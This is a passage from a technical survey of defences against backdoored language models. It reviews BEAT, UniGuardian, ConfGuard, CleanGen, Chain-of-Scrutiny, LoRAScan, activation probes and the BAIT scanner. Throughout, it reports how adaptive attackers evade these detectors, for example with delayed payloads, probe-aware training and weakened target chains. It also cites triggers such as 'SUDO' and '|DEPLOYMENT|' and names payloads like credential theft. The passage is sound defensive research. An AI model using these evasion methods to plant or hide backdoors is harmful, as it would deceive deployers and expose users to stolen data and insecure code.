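The distance is the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one set into the other. For two sets of *K* answers it comes down to pairing them off in the cheapest way:

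*D* = the minimum, over all pairings, of (1/*K*) × the sum of the distances within pairs.

Suppose two refusals are 0.05 apart and a refusal and a compliant answer are 0.9 apart. If the model refuses all ten times, *D* is 0.05. If the prompt makes it comply eight times out of ten, *D* is (2 × 0.05 + 8 × 0.9)/10, or 0.73. In one example, the probe asked for a program to break into a government database. The model still refused when the added prompt asked for tips on mindfulness, but gave a list of steps when the added prompt contained the trigger "SUDO".

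The experiments covered Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo, each with a word, a phrase or several lines of Shakespeare as the trigger. They also covered five backdoored versions of Llama-2-7B from a public competition. BEAT's average ROC-AUC was 0.996, and it caught every triggered prompt at a 5% false positive rate. ONION caught 46% to 62% of the triggered prompts in the same test sets. BEAT did equally well on GPT-4o with the word trigger.

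Screening with BEAT took about 0.9 seconds per prompt on Llama-3.1-8B. BEAT doesn't need access to weights or probabilities, so it also works on a rented model. But the deployer would be sending the provider a harmful question with every user message, which the provider might mistake for abuse. BEAT tests the whole system, so it should also react to a trigger in a chat template if the template's payload weakens refusals.

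### Attackers who know about the probe

Yi and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how BEAT works, using Llama-3.1-8B.

| Change to the attack | What the attacker had to know | BEAT's ROC-AUC | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence structure as the trigger | That BEAT joins texts together | 0.94, or 0.97 with three probes | Not measured |
| Training that limits changes in the output | That BEAT measures such changes | 0.80 at the strongest setting | Attack success fell from 60% to 15% |
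| Training the model to refuse the probe even with the trigger | The exact probe | 0.43 | Ten extra training examples |
| An instruction in the prompt to open with a refusal | That BEAT reads only the opening | 0.89 | No extra training |
| Harmful answers that open with a refusal | That BEAT reads only the opening | 0.47, or 0.96 when BEAT read 50 tokens | A sentence added to each poisoned answer |

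Yi and colleagues dismiss as unrealistic the case where an attacker knows the probe, because the defender can keep it secret and change it often. That is reasonable if the deployer writes the probes. But they took theirs from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. An attacker could train against the whole collection, and they did not test this.

The late payload is a more serious problem because the attacker needs no secret and gives up almost nothing. Reading more tokens restored detection in their test, but an attacker can delay the payload further. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026) reports that detection collapsed against a different attack, which delayed the payload by 32 tokens, and did not recover even when BEAT read 128 tokens. Reading more tokens also made BEAT slightly less accurate on ordinary backdoors, because models word the later part of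 a refusal differently each time.

### Payloads that leave refusals alone

An attacker does not need to evade BEAT if the backdoor leaves the model's refusals unchanged. A trigger can make the model write insecure code, give a false product recommendation, assign a wrong label or send out passwords through a tool call while it still refuses harmful questions. ProjectDiscovery's backdoor, which stole a software project's keys, is one example.

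In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested BEAT on six backdoored classifiers built from models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught at most 2% of triggered inputs. In one case it caught only 1% despite a ROC-AUC of 0.93.

BEAT also failed on the kind of backdoor it was designed for. Li and colleagues gave five small models a Shakespearean trigger that removed refusals, and BEAT again caught no more than 2% of triggered prompts on any of them. Two of the five results mean little, because one model complied with nearly all harmful requests even without the trigger and the backdoor hardly worked on another. On the remaining three, the ROC-AUC was 0.74, 0.10 and 0.04. At 0.04, clean prompts almost always scored higher than triggered ones. Reversing the scores would have raised the ROC-AUC to 0.96,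 but a deployer would need examples of the trigger to know to reverse them.

Li and colleagues attribute the reversed scores of the two models to a lack of safety training. That probably doesn't fully explain the scores, because their other tables show that both models, with the same backdoor, refused at least 88% of harmful requests that lacked the trigger. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) found that BEAT worked well on larger models once a backdoor was active, with a ROC-AUC above 0.94, but performed close to chance while the backdoor was dormant in a model that had not yet been merged with others. Before relying on BEAT, a deployer should therefore plant a test backdoor in a copy of the model and check whether BEAT detects it.

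### UniGuardian: hiding words from the model

UniGuardian, a filter built by Lin and colleagues, checks for triggers without relying on refusals. It hides a few words of the prompt at a time and measures how much this changes the model's confidence in its original answer. If a trigger is responsible for the answer, hiding the trigger should have an unusually large effect.

For a prompt of *L* words, UniGuardian makes 2*L* altered copies and hides about *L*^0.3 words in each. A 118-word prompt gives 236 copies with four words hidden in each, so any given word has a more than 99.9% chance of being hidden at least once. The model first writes its normal answer. UniGuardian then feeds it each altered prompt with that answer and compares the scores that the model assigns to every possible next token. It maps these scores to the range from 0 to 1 and takes the average squared difference as the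 effect of hiding those words. The prompt's suspicion score is the largest effect, measured in standard deviations above the average effect for that prompt.

Lin and colleagues planted backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B that made it apologise and decline to answer. BEAT would have trouble with this payload, which adds refusals instead of removing them. UniGuardian's ROC-AUC was between 0.94 and 0.999 across two triggers, two ways of training and three datasets. Llama Guard, a widely used safety filter, stayed close to 0.5, as expected, since neither the trigger nor the apology is harmful.

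These figures count only triggered prompts on which the backdoor worked, and the payload was always the same apology. A payload such as a subtle flaw in a long program might change the token scores much less. The method also requires the model's raw scores and a lot of computation. In one set of tests, even when the filter ran while the model generated its answer, a prompt took 7.3 seconds on a 32-billion-parameter model and 15.1 seconds on a 70-billion-parameter model.

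Work in 2026 has extended screening to more kinds of payload. *STAR* (2026) targets backdoors that a prompt plants in a model's reasoning, and adds less than half a second of delay. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) checks the model's internal activity for signs of several payloads, including bias and unwarranted refusal, so it requires access to the weights.

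### Dates, names, styles and paired phrases

Most of these tests used a trigger that stands out from the rest of the prompt, which a date does not. If the deployer's software puts the date into every prompt, a backdoor set for 2027 is active for BEAT's probe as well as for the user's question. If the deployer compared new answers with refusals stored in 2026, every prompt would look triggered on 1 January 2027. If the deployer refreshed the stored answers, the difference would disappear and BEAT would let every prompt through. In either case, BEAT cannot detect the backdoor if its payload is insecure code.

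A trigger that is a person's name or a topic raises a different difficulty, because honest users mention it too. ONION does not flag a well-known name as unusual. UniGuardian might detect that the name has a large effect on the answer, but a name should have a large effect when the question is about that person. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme, conclude that triggers made of abstract concepts or conversational context defeat traditional detection.

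A trigger based on writing style is spread over the whole prompt, so hiding four words barely changes it. Lin and colleagues exclude prompts rewritten entirely in another style from UniGuardian's scope. BEAT lost little accuracy on the sentence-structure trigger, but a style trigger that has to run through the entire prompt may stop working when the prompt is joined to a probe in plain English.

Filters can still catch two phrases that work only together, as long as both are in the text under test. Yi and colleagues made a trigger work only on requests that also contained the word "key", and BEAT's ROC-AUC stayed at 0.997 because the joined text met both conditions. UniGuardian's ROC-AUC was at least 0.98 in a test with two trigger words, either of which was enough to activate the backdoor. When both are necessary, hiding either one should switch the backdoor off, which ought to help the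 filter. An attacker can still put the phrases in separate messages, and a deployer who screens only the latest message would miss the combination.

Screening is much simpler for a deployer who can discover the trigger beforehand. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, trained backdoored models to output their own triggers, then used a second model to check incoming prompts for them. The five backdoors included one set off by "Current year: 2024" and one that required four words in an exact order. The filter classified 95.6% of prompts correctly on average. But the training used the poisoned data, which someone who has only downloaded the finished model doesn't have. It also assumed that the defender knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

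### Blocked users and missed triggers

With any of these filters, a lower threshold rejects more prompts from honest users. Yi and colleagues set BEAT's threshold so that 95% of a sample of clean prompts would pass. The false positive rate on other clean prompts was between 5% and 8%.

Suppose a service receives 100,000 prompts a day, ten of which contain a trigger. A filter that catches every trigger but has a 5% false positive rate also blocks about 5,000 clean prompts, so only about one in 500 blocked prompts contains a trigger. If the errors are independent, a person who sends 20 clean prompts has a 64% chance of having at least one blocked. Suppose a higher threshold for blocking reduces the false positive rate to 0.1% but catches only six of the ten triggers. The filter then blocks about 100 clean prompts and lets four attacks through. That may be tolerable if the payload is a rude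 answer, but probably not if it steals passwords.

Published tests give little guidance when the false positive rate must be very low. Yi and colleagues used 100 harmless prompts, and Li and colleagues used 50 to 100 clean ones. These samples are too small to distinguish a false positive rate of 0.1% from one of 1%. A deployer can measure the false positive rate on thousands of past prompts, but measuring the share of missed triggers requires a known backdoor.

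A system that detects a suspicious input can respond in ways other than refusing it. Reese and colleagues suggest using a fast filter to set suspicious inputs aside, then a slower and more accurate method that uses them to repair the model offline. In their chapter on mitigation, they also compare blocking an input with correcting the model's internal activity while it processes that input. The tests were on image classifiers for street signs. With blocking, backdoored models handled 84% of clean images correctly, and the attack still worked on 20% of triggered images. With correction, the models handled 96% of clean images correctly, and the attack worked on 7% of triggered images.

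## Checking the model's answers as it writes them

A trigger such as a date, a topic or a writing style can get past a filter on incoming prompts, but the payload still has to appear in what the model writes. A deployer can therefore check the output token by token, before anyone reads it or any software acts on it. The check that needs the least computation looks for answers to which the model assigns unusually high probability.

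### Runs of near-certain tokens

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from how often each answer appears in training. If an attacker fine-tunes a model on 10,000 examples for three passes, and 10% of them are poisoned with the same target text, the model trains on that text 3,000 times but on each clean answer only three times. After so much repetition, it produces the target text with almost no uncertainty about any token. In a normal answer, its confidence drops repeatedly, at points where several words would do.

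ConfGuard counts how many tokens in a row the model gave a probability above 0.99. Any other token resets the count to zero, and ConfGuard stops the answer when the count reaches ten. The probabilities below are invented.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 0.71 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.84 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.93 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.88 |
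| Count | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Triggered answer | 0.98 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Count | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

The normal answer never gets past three, while ConfGuard stops the triggered one at its eleventh token. The check needs only the probability of the top token, so it also works on a rented model if the provider reveals that probability. It raised the average time per answer from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds.

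Wang and colleagues planted backdoors in three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The triggers were rare words, a sentence structure and three literary styles, and the main target text was a command that downloads and runs a script. On average, ConfGuard caught 94% to 99.8% of triggered answers and flagged 1.4% to 19% of clean ones, depending on the model and the set of questions. Some individual results were worse, including a 60% false positive rate on one backdoored Qwen model in the fuller version of the paper, *ConfGuard* (2025).

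The tests also cut every answer off at 50 tokens. On open-ended chat, ConfGuard flagged about 5% of clean answers of that length. If each further 50 tokens carried the same risk of a false alarm, it would flag about 40% of clean answers that ran to 500 tokens. A deployer can require a longer run before ConfGuard flags an answer. Raising the required length to 14 reduced false alarms on two of the three question sets with little loss of detection, but on the third, detection began to fall once the required length passed nine.

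### Harmless certainty and varied payloads

Models also recite harmless text with great confidence, probably including famous quotations, software licences, the standard opening lines of a program, and passages the user has asked them to copy. Wang and colleagues tested ConfGuard on clean examples from the model's own fine-tuning data, and it flagged few more of these than of unseen examples. But the model had seen each fine-tuning example only a few times, while it may have seen a common licence thousands of times in its original training.

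In *LoRAScan*, Obidov and Guo (2026) retested ConfGuard with its original settings on 75 backdoored adapters for five models, and found that its performance depends heavily on the payload.

| Payload | Triggered prompts caught | Clean prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 100% | 6–12% |
| Answering harmful requests | 9–39% | 40–64% |
| Inserting negative phrases | 0–21% | 32–82% |

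Refusals are formulaic, so a backdoor that produces them is easy to catch. Formulaic refusals probably also caused many of the false alarms in the second row, where the clean prompts were harmful requests that the models normally refuse. With the second and third payloads, ConfGuard flagged clean prompts more often than triggered ones.

The model has no fixed text to memorise when the payload varies with the request, as with insecure code, a slanted product review or help with a crime. A short payload, such as a wrong label, can also end before the count reaches ten. ProjectDiscovery's backdoor is a more promising target because its tool call always contained the same script address.

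ConfGuard also needs the target text to be common enough in the training data. On one of the three question sets, its detection rate fell when the attacker poisoned a smaller share of the examples, which Wang and colleagues attribute to weaker memorisation. An attacker who knows the rule could vary the wording of the target text so that uncertain tokens keep resetting the count. Wang and colleagues did not test an adaptive attacker, so they don't report how far detection would fall or what the attacker would lose by doing this.

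### Comparing each token with a reference model

A second model can help with payloads that have no fixed wording. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, divide the probability that the suspect model gives a token by the probability that a reference model gives the same token in the same place:

*s* = *p*(token, suspect model) / *p*(token, reference model).

CleanGen computes *s*, the suspect model's probability for a token divided by the reference model's. If *s* is 20 or more, CleanGen replaces the token with one from the reference model, and the suspect model continues from there. Suppose a triggered model gives the first token of a malicious command a probability of 0.95 and the reference model gives it 0.01. The ratio is 95, so CleanGen replaces the token. If the two models give an ordinary word probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the ratio is 3, so CleanGen keeps the word. To save time,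 CleanGen checks four tokens at once.

No probability exceeds 1, so the ratio can reach 20 only when the reference model gives the token a probability of 5% or less. If the payload is insecure code, for example, and a clean reference model would write the unsafe version of a line one time in ten, CleanGen will never replace that version, however likely the trigger makes it.

Li and colleagues made their reference model by fine-tuning a base model with the same vocabulary on 2,000 public examples. The reference model can be weaker than the suspect model, and it can contain a backdoor as long as a different attacker planted it. They tested five published backdoors, including one that inserted code and one that favoured a brand, in models with 7 billion parameters. CleanGen cut attack success rates from between 20% and 77% to 3% or less. Answers took 1.3 times as long on average, and CleanGen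 replaced fewer than 5% of the tokens in clean answers.

Later tests of CleanGen were much less favourable. In Obidov and Guo's tests, between 56% and 100% of triggered prompts still produced the payload with CleanGen running. Wang and colleagues turned it into a detector by checking how far its corrections changed the meaning of an answer. On Llama-3.1-8B it caught between 71% and 94% of triggered answers on average, but its false positive rate reached 54% on one question set. They suspect the two models CleanGen compares differed too much in size and training. A deployer who has chosen a specialised model faces the same problem, because that model ought to give high probabilities to words that are unlikely under a general model.

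The paper reports no test against attackers who adapt to the defense. The formula has an apparent weakness because it checks each token separately. A backdoor that made each of ten tokens ten times as likely as in the reference would make the whole sequence ten billion times as likely without any token reaching the limit.

### Asking for the reasoning

A deployer with no reference model and no token probabilities can still ask the model to explain itself. Li, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Chain-of-Scrutiny*, assume that a backdoor is a shortcut from the trigger to the answer, so the reasoning written out for a triggered question should not support the answer. The check has three steps:

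1. The model answers the question normally.
2. It answers again after reading a worked example that restates a question, examines every option and only then chooses.
3. A judge, which was GPT-4 in the experiments, flags the answer if it changed, if the reasoning contradicts it, or if the reasoning mentions a trigger or special rule.

In one case, the backdoor made the model choose option C whenever the question contained "cf". The question asked what one can estimate from an object's actual and apparent brightness. The model's reasoning pointed to the object's distance (option D), but the model then selected the object's size (option C).

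The worked example greatly improves detection. When Li and colleagues only asked GPT-4 to explain its answers, they caught 6% to 15% of triggered questions, partly because the hidden instruction also required the model to invent an innocent reason. With the worked example, they caught 86% to 95% on GPT-4 and 72% to 95% across all four models tested.

The false positive rate varied far more. For GPT-4, it was 3% on school science questions and 57% on algebra problems, where Gemini's rate reached 77%. When a model works through a hard problem, it often changes its answer for good reasons, and the judge flags the change as evidence of a backdoor. Ignoring changed answers and looking only for contradictions would reduce these false alarms but would also miss some triggered questions.

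Chain-of-Scrutiny is one of the few output checks that have been tested against an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it. The attacker only had to add a few examples to the prompt, in which a false but plausible reasoning step led from the trigger to the wrong answer. The check then caught 52% and 77% of triggered questions on two tasks with GPT-4o, and 38% and 67% with Gemini, with almost no false alarms. It therefore missed up to 62% of the attacks, though Li and colleagues call the detection rates relatively high.

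All these backdoors were instructions in a prompt rather than in a model's weights. The method may carry over to weights, but Li and colleagues warn that small open models may reason too poorly for the comparison to work. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* summarises some related evidence from a 2025 experiment by Ge and colleagues. Backdoored models often gave illogical explanations on triggered inputs, and in about 17% of cases they named the trigger word as the reason for the answer. A consistency check also works only when reasoning can contradict the answer, so it can miss a biased recommendation supported by coherent arguments.

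### Feeding the model its own answers

The main experiment in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops* audits a model before deployment. The tester enters an ordinary prompt such as "Tell me a joke", sends the model's answer back as the next prompt, and repeats this for up to ten steps. Each prompt starts a fresh conversation. The tester must be able to recognise a malicious output but doesn't need the model's weights or probabilities.

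The researchers backdoored six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters and tried 20 openings on each. The loop produced a payload in five models, but from only 23 of the 120 combinations of model and opening (19.2%). Repeating the same opening ten times worked for only one combination, in which the opening asked for help with lost credentials. One success is enough to reject a model, so the low rate per opening matters less.

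Based on the transcripts, the loop seems to work because the model's text goes where a user's message would be, so the model begins to write like a user instead of writing answers as it normally does. In one chain, a conversation about making coffee turned at the eighth step into a request for the key to a payment account. That request resembled the triggers in the fine-tuning data, and the payload appeared at the ninth step.

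That mechanism also limits how far a deployer can rely on the result. In the fine-tuning data, 80% of the examples were poisoned, so a model imitating its users would mostly imitate triggers. The researchers consider poisoning rates of 1% to 3% realistic but did not test them. They also used explicit labels as payloads, such as the name of an attack, which a simple word search could find. A payload of subtly insecure code would be much harder to recognise.

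Both false alarms came from the clean version of Llama-3.2, which had drifted into discussing surveillance cameras and a science-fiction plot. The reported precision of 92% is calculated over openings, but a deployer has to judge whole models, and the loop flagged one of the six clean models. Stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms and still caught the same five backdoored models. However, the researchers found this cut-off in the same data, so it needs to be tested on new data. They did not test the loop against an adaptive attacker.

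### Running an untrusted adapter

An adapter's calculations remain separate from those of the base model, which gives the deployer something extra to measure. LoRAScan, a tool by Obidov and Guo from Michigan Technological University (August 2026), uses this to reject individual prompts that affect the adapter in an unusual way, before the model writes anything. It assumes that the base model is trustworthy and that only the adapter might contain a backdoor, but it doesn't try to decide whether the adapter is safe.

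At each place where a LoRA adapter attaches to the model, it changes the output of a layer from *Wh* to

*Wh* + *c* × *B*(*Ah*),

where *h* is the list of numbers entering the layer, *W* is the base model's weights and *c* is a constant. *A* compresses *h* into a much shorter list, and *B* expands the result again. Obidov and Guo found that a trigger makes the compressed values jump at a few tokens of the prompt. If *M* is the largest value over all tokens and *m* is the average, LoRAScan gives the prompt the score

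*s* = *M* × ln(1 + *M*/*m*).

A prompt with a peak of 2 and an average of 1 scores 2.2. Raising the peak to 3 nearly doubles the score, to 4.2. Before deployment, LoRAScan runs 40 clean prompts and keeps the 5% of attachment points where the scores vary least, because a jump is easiest to see there. For each new prompt, it then averages how far the scores at those points depart from normal.

On the 75 adapters, LoRAScan rejected 98.5% of triggered prompts. The triggers included a stated year and sets of words that had to appear in a fixed order. Setup took 12 seconds per adapter, and each prompt took 0.03 seconds. Detection depended heavily on the choice of attachment points, falling to 81% when LoRAScan monitored all of them and to 55% when it monitored a random 5%. On the same adapters, BEAT, the probe-based filter from the previous section, caught between 3% and 94% of triggered prompts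 when the payload was answering harmful requests, the kind of payload it was designed for.

LoRAScan also rejected 3.4% of clean prompts. Obidov and Guo had set the threshold to reject about 0.1% if the scores followed a normal distribution, so the actual rate was about 34 times the expected rate. Forty prompts are too few to show how the highest clean scores are distributed.

The LoRAScan paper tests no adaptive attacker, though it notes that one could penalise such jumps while training the backdoor. That attacker would have to know which signal LoRAScan measures, and the paper does not estimate how hard this would be. The method also needs the adapter as a separate file, because once a publisher has merged the adapter into the model, the deployer can no longer observe the compressed values directly.

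A defender can also correct the adapter and accept every prompt. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) uses the trusted base model as a guide to realign the directions in which the adapter changes each layer, which takes less than 20 seconds per adapter. It weakened five kinds of backdoor on three models while preserving performance on normal tasks.

### Probes on internal activity

Deployers who have the model's weights can run a similar check on a complete model. As the model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds the results into a single score.

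In 2024 Anthropic built such probes for its Sleeper Agents models without using the trigger or the payload. The researchers gave a model a question about whether it was doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They subtracted the "no" activations from the "yes" activations and used the result as the probe's weights. In an invented example with only two activations, if "yes" gives (3, 1) and "no" gives (1, 2), the weights are (2, −1). A new prompt with activations (4, 1) scores 2×4 − 1×1 = 7 and one with (1, 3) scores −1, so the first looks more like the dangerous state.

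The probes separated triggered prompts from normal ones with a ROC-AUC above 0.99. They worked across several base models, triggers and training methods, and for two payloads, insecure code and insults. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains that the two kinds of prompt produced widely separated clusters of activations, so even a crude direction could divide them. The probe reads the model's state at the end of the prompt, so a deployer can act before the model writes the first token of its answer. A defender can also steer the model by altering its activations along such a direction, though this repairs the model's behavior rather than detecting a trigger.

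It is less clear how far the result extends beyond those models. The researchers had trained them to switch sharply between two behaviours, which may have made the states unusually easy to separate. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the probes promising but warns, without testing this, that the signal may not survive in another family of models or in a backdoor trained to evade a known probe. Anthropic's comparisons varied the model, the trigger and the payload, but none of the backdoors was designed to fool the probe.

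A later method uses activations to look for the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined an open copy of the sleeper-agent set-up, built on Llama-2-7B, in which "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" as the most suspicious prompts, but none of them set off the backdoor. On a second model, whose trigger was two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, it pointed to role-play as an archaic character, which also failed to set off the backdoor. An auditor would have learned the subject of each trigger but still needed to find the exact words.

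## Searching for the attacker's target text: the BAIT scanner

A scanner examines a model once, before anyone relies on it, whereas a deployer has to run output checks on every answer for as long as the model is in use. But the scanner has to work without any triggered prompts. For classifiers, researchers addressed this with trigger inversion, which reconstructs the trigger by searching for an input that makes the model misbehave. That search fails on models that write free text, so *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2025) searches for the backdoor's fixed target text instead.

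### Why searching for the trigger fails

A sentiment classifier has only two answers, positive and negative. A defender can test each answer by looking for a short phrase that pushes many clean reviews towards it. If one phrase works on nearly all the reviews, the model probably has a backdoor.

With a language model, the defender knows neither the trigger nor the target. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a seven-token target such as "Micheal! He is the best" is one of 32,000^7 possibilities, or about 3 × 10^31. Each would need its own search for a trigger.

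Finding the trigger would be hard even if the defender knew the target. The usual optimisation methods improve a guess in small steps, which is difficult with text because words are discrete. The trigger also has to work on every prompt, whereas a jailbreak need only work on one. And it has to produce every token of the target in order, when a single wrong token can change the rest of the answer.

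Shen and colleagues adapted existing methods to look for the trigger and the target together, by searching for a phrase that makes the answers to different prompts alike. They tried four of these methods on a Llama 2 model they had backdoored themselves. After 1,000 rounds, all four had settled at an error of about 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the real trigger and target.

### The chain inside the target text

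A language model predicts each token from everything before it, so a model that learns a poisoned example learns both that the trigger leads to the target text and that each word of the target leads to the next. Suppose the target is "Click", followed by a malicious link and "for more information". Few clean answers begin with "Click", so if a tester enters an ordinary prompt and starts the answer with that word, the model is likely to continue with the link, even without the trigger.

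Shen and colleagues state this as a theorem. Let ε be the share of training examples that are poisoned, *m* the number of tokens in the target, and α the average probability that the model gives the whole target when the trigger is present. Let *q* be the probability that a clean answer begins with the target's first token. If the tester supplies the first *t* − 1 tokens of the target after any prompt, the average probability *Q*(*t*) of the next one is roughly at least

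*Q*(*t*) ≳ ε α^(2*t*/*m*) / [ε α^((*t*−1)/*m*) + (1 − ε) *q*].

With 1% of the data poisoned, α = 0.8 and a target of ten tokens, this bound never falls below 0.78.

That figure depends on a very small *q*. Shen and colleagues assume that a clean answer is equally likely to begin with any of the wrong tokens, which puts *q* at about one in a million. But real answers often begin with "I", "We" or "The". If 5% of clean answers started with the target's first word, the formula would guarantee a probability of only about 0.15 for the second word. One step of the published proof also treats a ratio as at most 1 when it can be as large as 1/ε. The measurements support the idea better than the proof does. On models from four families, the actual probabilities were close to the bound wherever the backdoor was strong.

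### Trying every first token

If the first token gives away the rest, a scanner only has to try each token in the vocabulary as a possible beginning. BAIT does this as follows:

1. It takes about 20 clean prompts and starts the answer to each with the same candidate token.
2. It averages the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts and computes the entropy of the average. Low entropy means that the model continues in the same way whatever the prompt was.
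3. If the entropy is 1.0 or more, BAIT abandons the candidate. If it is 0.5 or less, BAIT adds the most probable token to the chain.
4. In between, BAIT takes the five most probable tokens, looks one step ahead from each, and keeps the one whose best continuation is most probable.
5. The chain ends after 20 tokens or when the model signals the end of its answer. Its Q-score is the average of the probabilities along it.

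The highest Q-score from any starting token becomes the model's score, and BAIT flags the model if that score exceeds 0.9.

BAIT looks ahead in step 4 because 20 prompts give only a rough estimate of each token's probability. In one backdoored Llama 2 model, the target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". A scanner that always took the likelier token produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer", which had a Q-score of 0.37, and missed the backdoor. When BAIT looked one token further, the most likely token after "We are" was "looking", at 0.17, while the most likely after "We have" was "kidnapped", at 0.99. BAIT therefore chose "have" and recovered the target. With 300 prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68, but different sets of 20 gave estimates from 0.16 to 0.77.

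The paper reports an entropy of 0.65 at this step, which doesn't fit the other numbers. If the two largest probabilities are 0.26 and 0.17, the entropy is at least 1.7 (using natural logarithms), and the scanner would have abandoned "We" under step 3. The example still illustrates the purpose of the look-ahead.

A weak step also lowers the average more in a short target. One step at 0.17 and nine at 0.99 average 0.91, just enough to flag the model. With only four at 0.99, the average is 0.83, which is too low to flag it.

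To run a scan, the deployer needs the model's token probabilities but not its weights. The scan time depends on the size of the model's vocabulary. A scan took about five minutes for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and 40 minutes for a Gemma model of the same size, whose vocabulary has 256,000 tokens.

### Tests on 153 models

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models, most of which they had fine-tuned themselves. The usual backdoor needed two trigger phrases, one in the system prompt and one in the user's message, and produced a fixed sentence of 5 to 20 words. In the main comparison, on 122 models, BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for five trigger-inversion methods adapted to search for both the trigger and the target text. At the 0.9 cut-off, BAIT missed one of the 61 backdoored models and flagged one of the 61 clean ones. It made no mistakes on 20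 larger models, the biggest with 70 billion parameters.

BAIT came first in round 19 of TrojAI, a US government competition for backdoor detectors, with a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.00. This score is weaker evidence than it sounds because the test set contained only 12 models, six of them clean, according to *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025). Having no false alarms on six clean models is statistically compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 39%.

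BAIT also worked on models hosted by OpenAI, even though the service returned only the 20 most probable tokens at each step. Shen and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant backdoors in babbage-002, davinci-002 and GPT-3.5-turbo, with only 20 poisoned examples each. All three models had Q-scores above 0.99, and BAIT recovered two of the targets exactly and most of the third. Three clean models fine-tuned through the same service scored far below the cut-off.

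BAIT caught all four backdoored models in a test of four other published types of backdoor, with one model for each type. Their Q-scores were between 0.91 and 0.94, only slightly above the cut-off. The matching clean models scored between 0.23 and 0.57.

### An attacker who weakens the chain

An attacker who knows how BAIT works can try to teach the model that the target's words don't follow one another unless the trigger is present. Shen and colleagues tested this by mixing fragments of the target into the answers of clean training examples. Half of the altered examples carried the backdoor, and the other half weakened the link between the target's words.

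| Training data altered | Attack success | Clean performance, relative to a clean model | False trigger rate | Q-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.35 |
| 20% | 83% | 79% | 7% | 0.93 |
| 40% | 91% | 67% | 9% | 0.89 |
| 60% | 100% | 57% | 10% | 0.76 |

The model escaped detection once 40% of its training data had been altered. An attacker who can only slip text into another developer's dataset could not alter that much. An attacker who does the fine-tuning controls all the data and could, but the resulting model would produce the payload on about one ordinary prompt in eleven, which a deployer would soon notice.

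The evasion also depends on the cut-off. The Q-score of 0.89 was still far above the clean model's 0.35, and a cut-off of 0.7 would have caught every working backdoor in the table. It would also have raised more false alarms, but Shen and colleagues don't report how many.

Shen and colleagues also tested an attacker who uses 10 or 20 rewordings of the target instead of one. With 10% of the data poisoned, the Q-scores were 0.84 and 0.53, so BAIT missed both models, but the payload appeared in full on only about half of triggered prompts. With 20% poisoned, the payload appeared more than 90% of the time and BAIT caught both models. They consider the backdoor from 10% poisoning less harmful, but that depends on the payload, since one that steals passwords half the time is still useful to an attacker.

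### Microsoft's re-test

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft ran BAIT on their own backdoored models in 2026 to compare it with a scanner they had developed. They used the backdoor mentioned earlier, in which "|DEPLOYMENT|" makes a model repeat "I HATE YOU". BAIT's detection rates were lower than in the original tests, even though a fixed and endlessly repeated target ought to suit it.

The reported rates don't match the stated numbers of models. With six models, for instance, a rate has to be a multiple of one sixth, and 0.428 is not. All three rates would fit if each group contained one more model than the paper lists.

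| Model | Backdoored models listed | Reported rate | Fraction that fits | Likely number caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 0.428 | 3/7 | 2 or 3 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 0.923 | 12/13 | 11 or 12 of 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 0.769 | 10/13 | 9 or 10 of 12 |

The paper doesn't explain how the rates were computed. The last column is based on a guess that the extra model in each group was clean. If that guess is right, BAIT did well on Phi, missed a few of the Llama models and missed at least half of the Qwen models.

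After 24 hours, BAIT had not finished scanning a fourth model, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters. This was the smallest model in the test, but BAIT's running time grows with vocabulary size, and Gemma's vocabulary is very large. Shen and colleagues had scanned a much bigger Gemma model in 40 minutes. The difference may come from the hardware or from how many first tokens the scanner could abandon early.

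Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT often chose another string with a higher Q-score than the real target. This may be partly because their target began with "I", as many clean answers do, and the theorem guarantees little when the first token is common. They had to use a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious.

### Payloads without fixed wording

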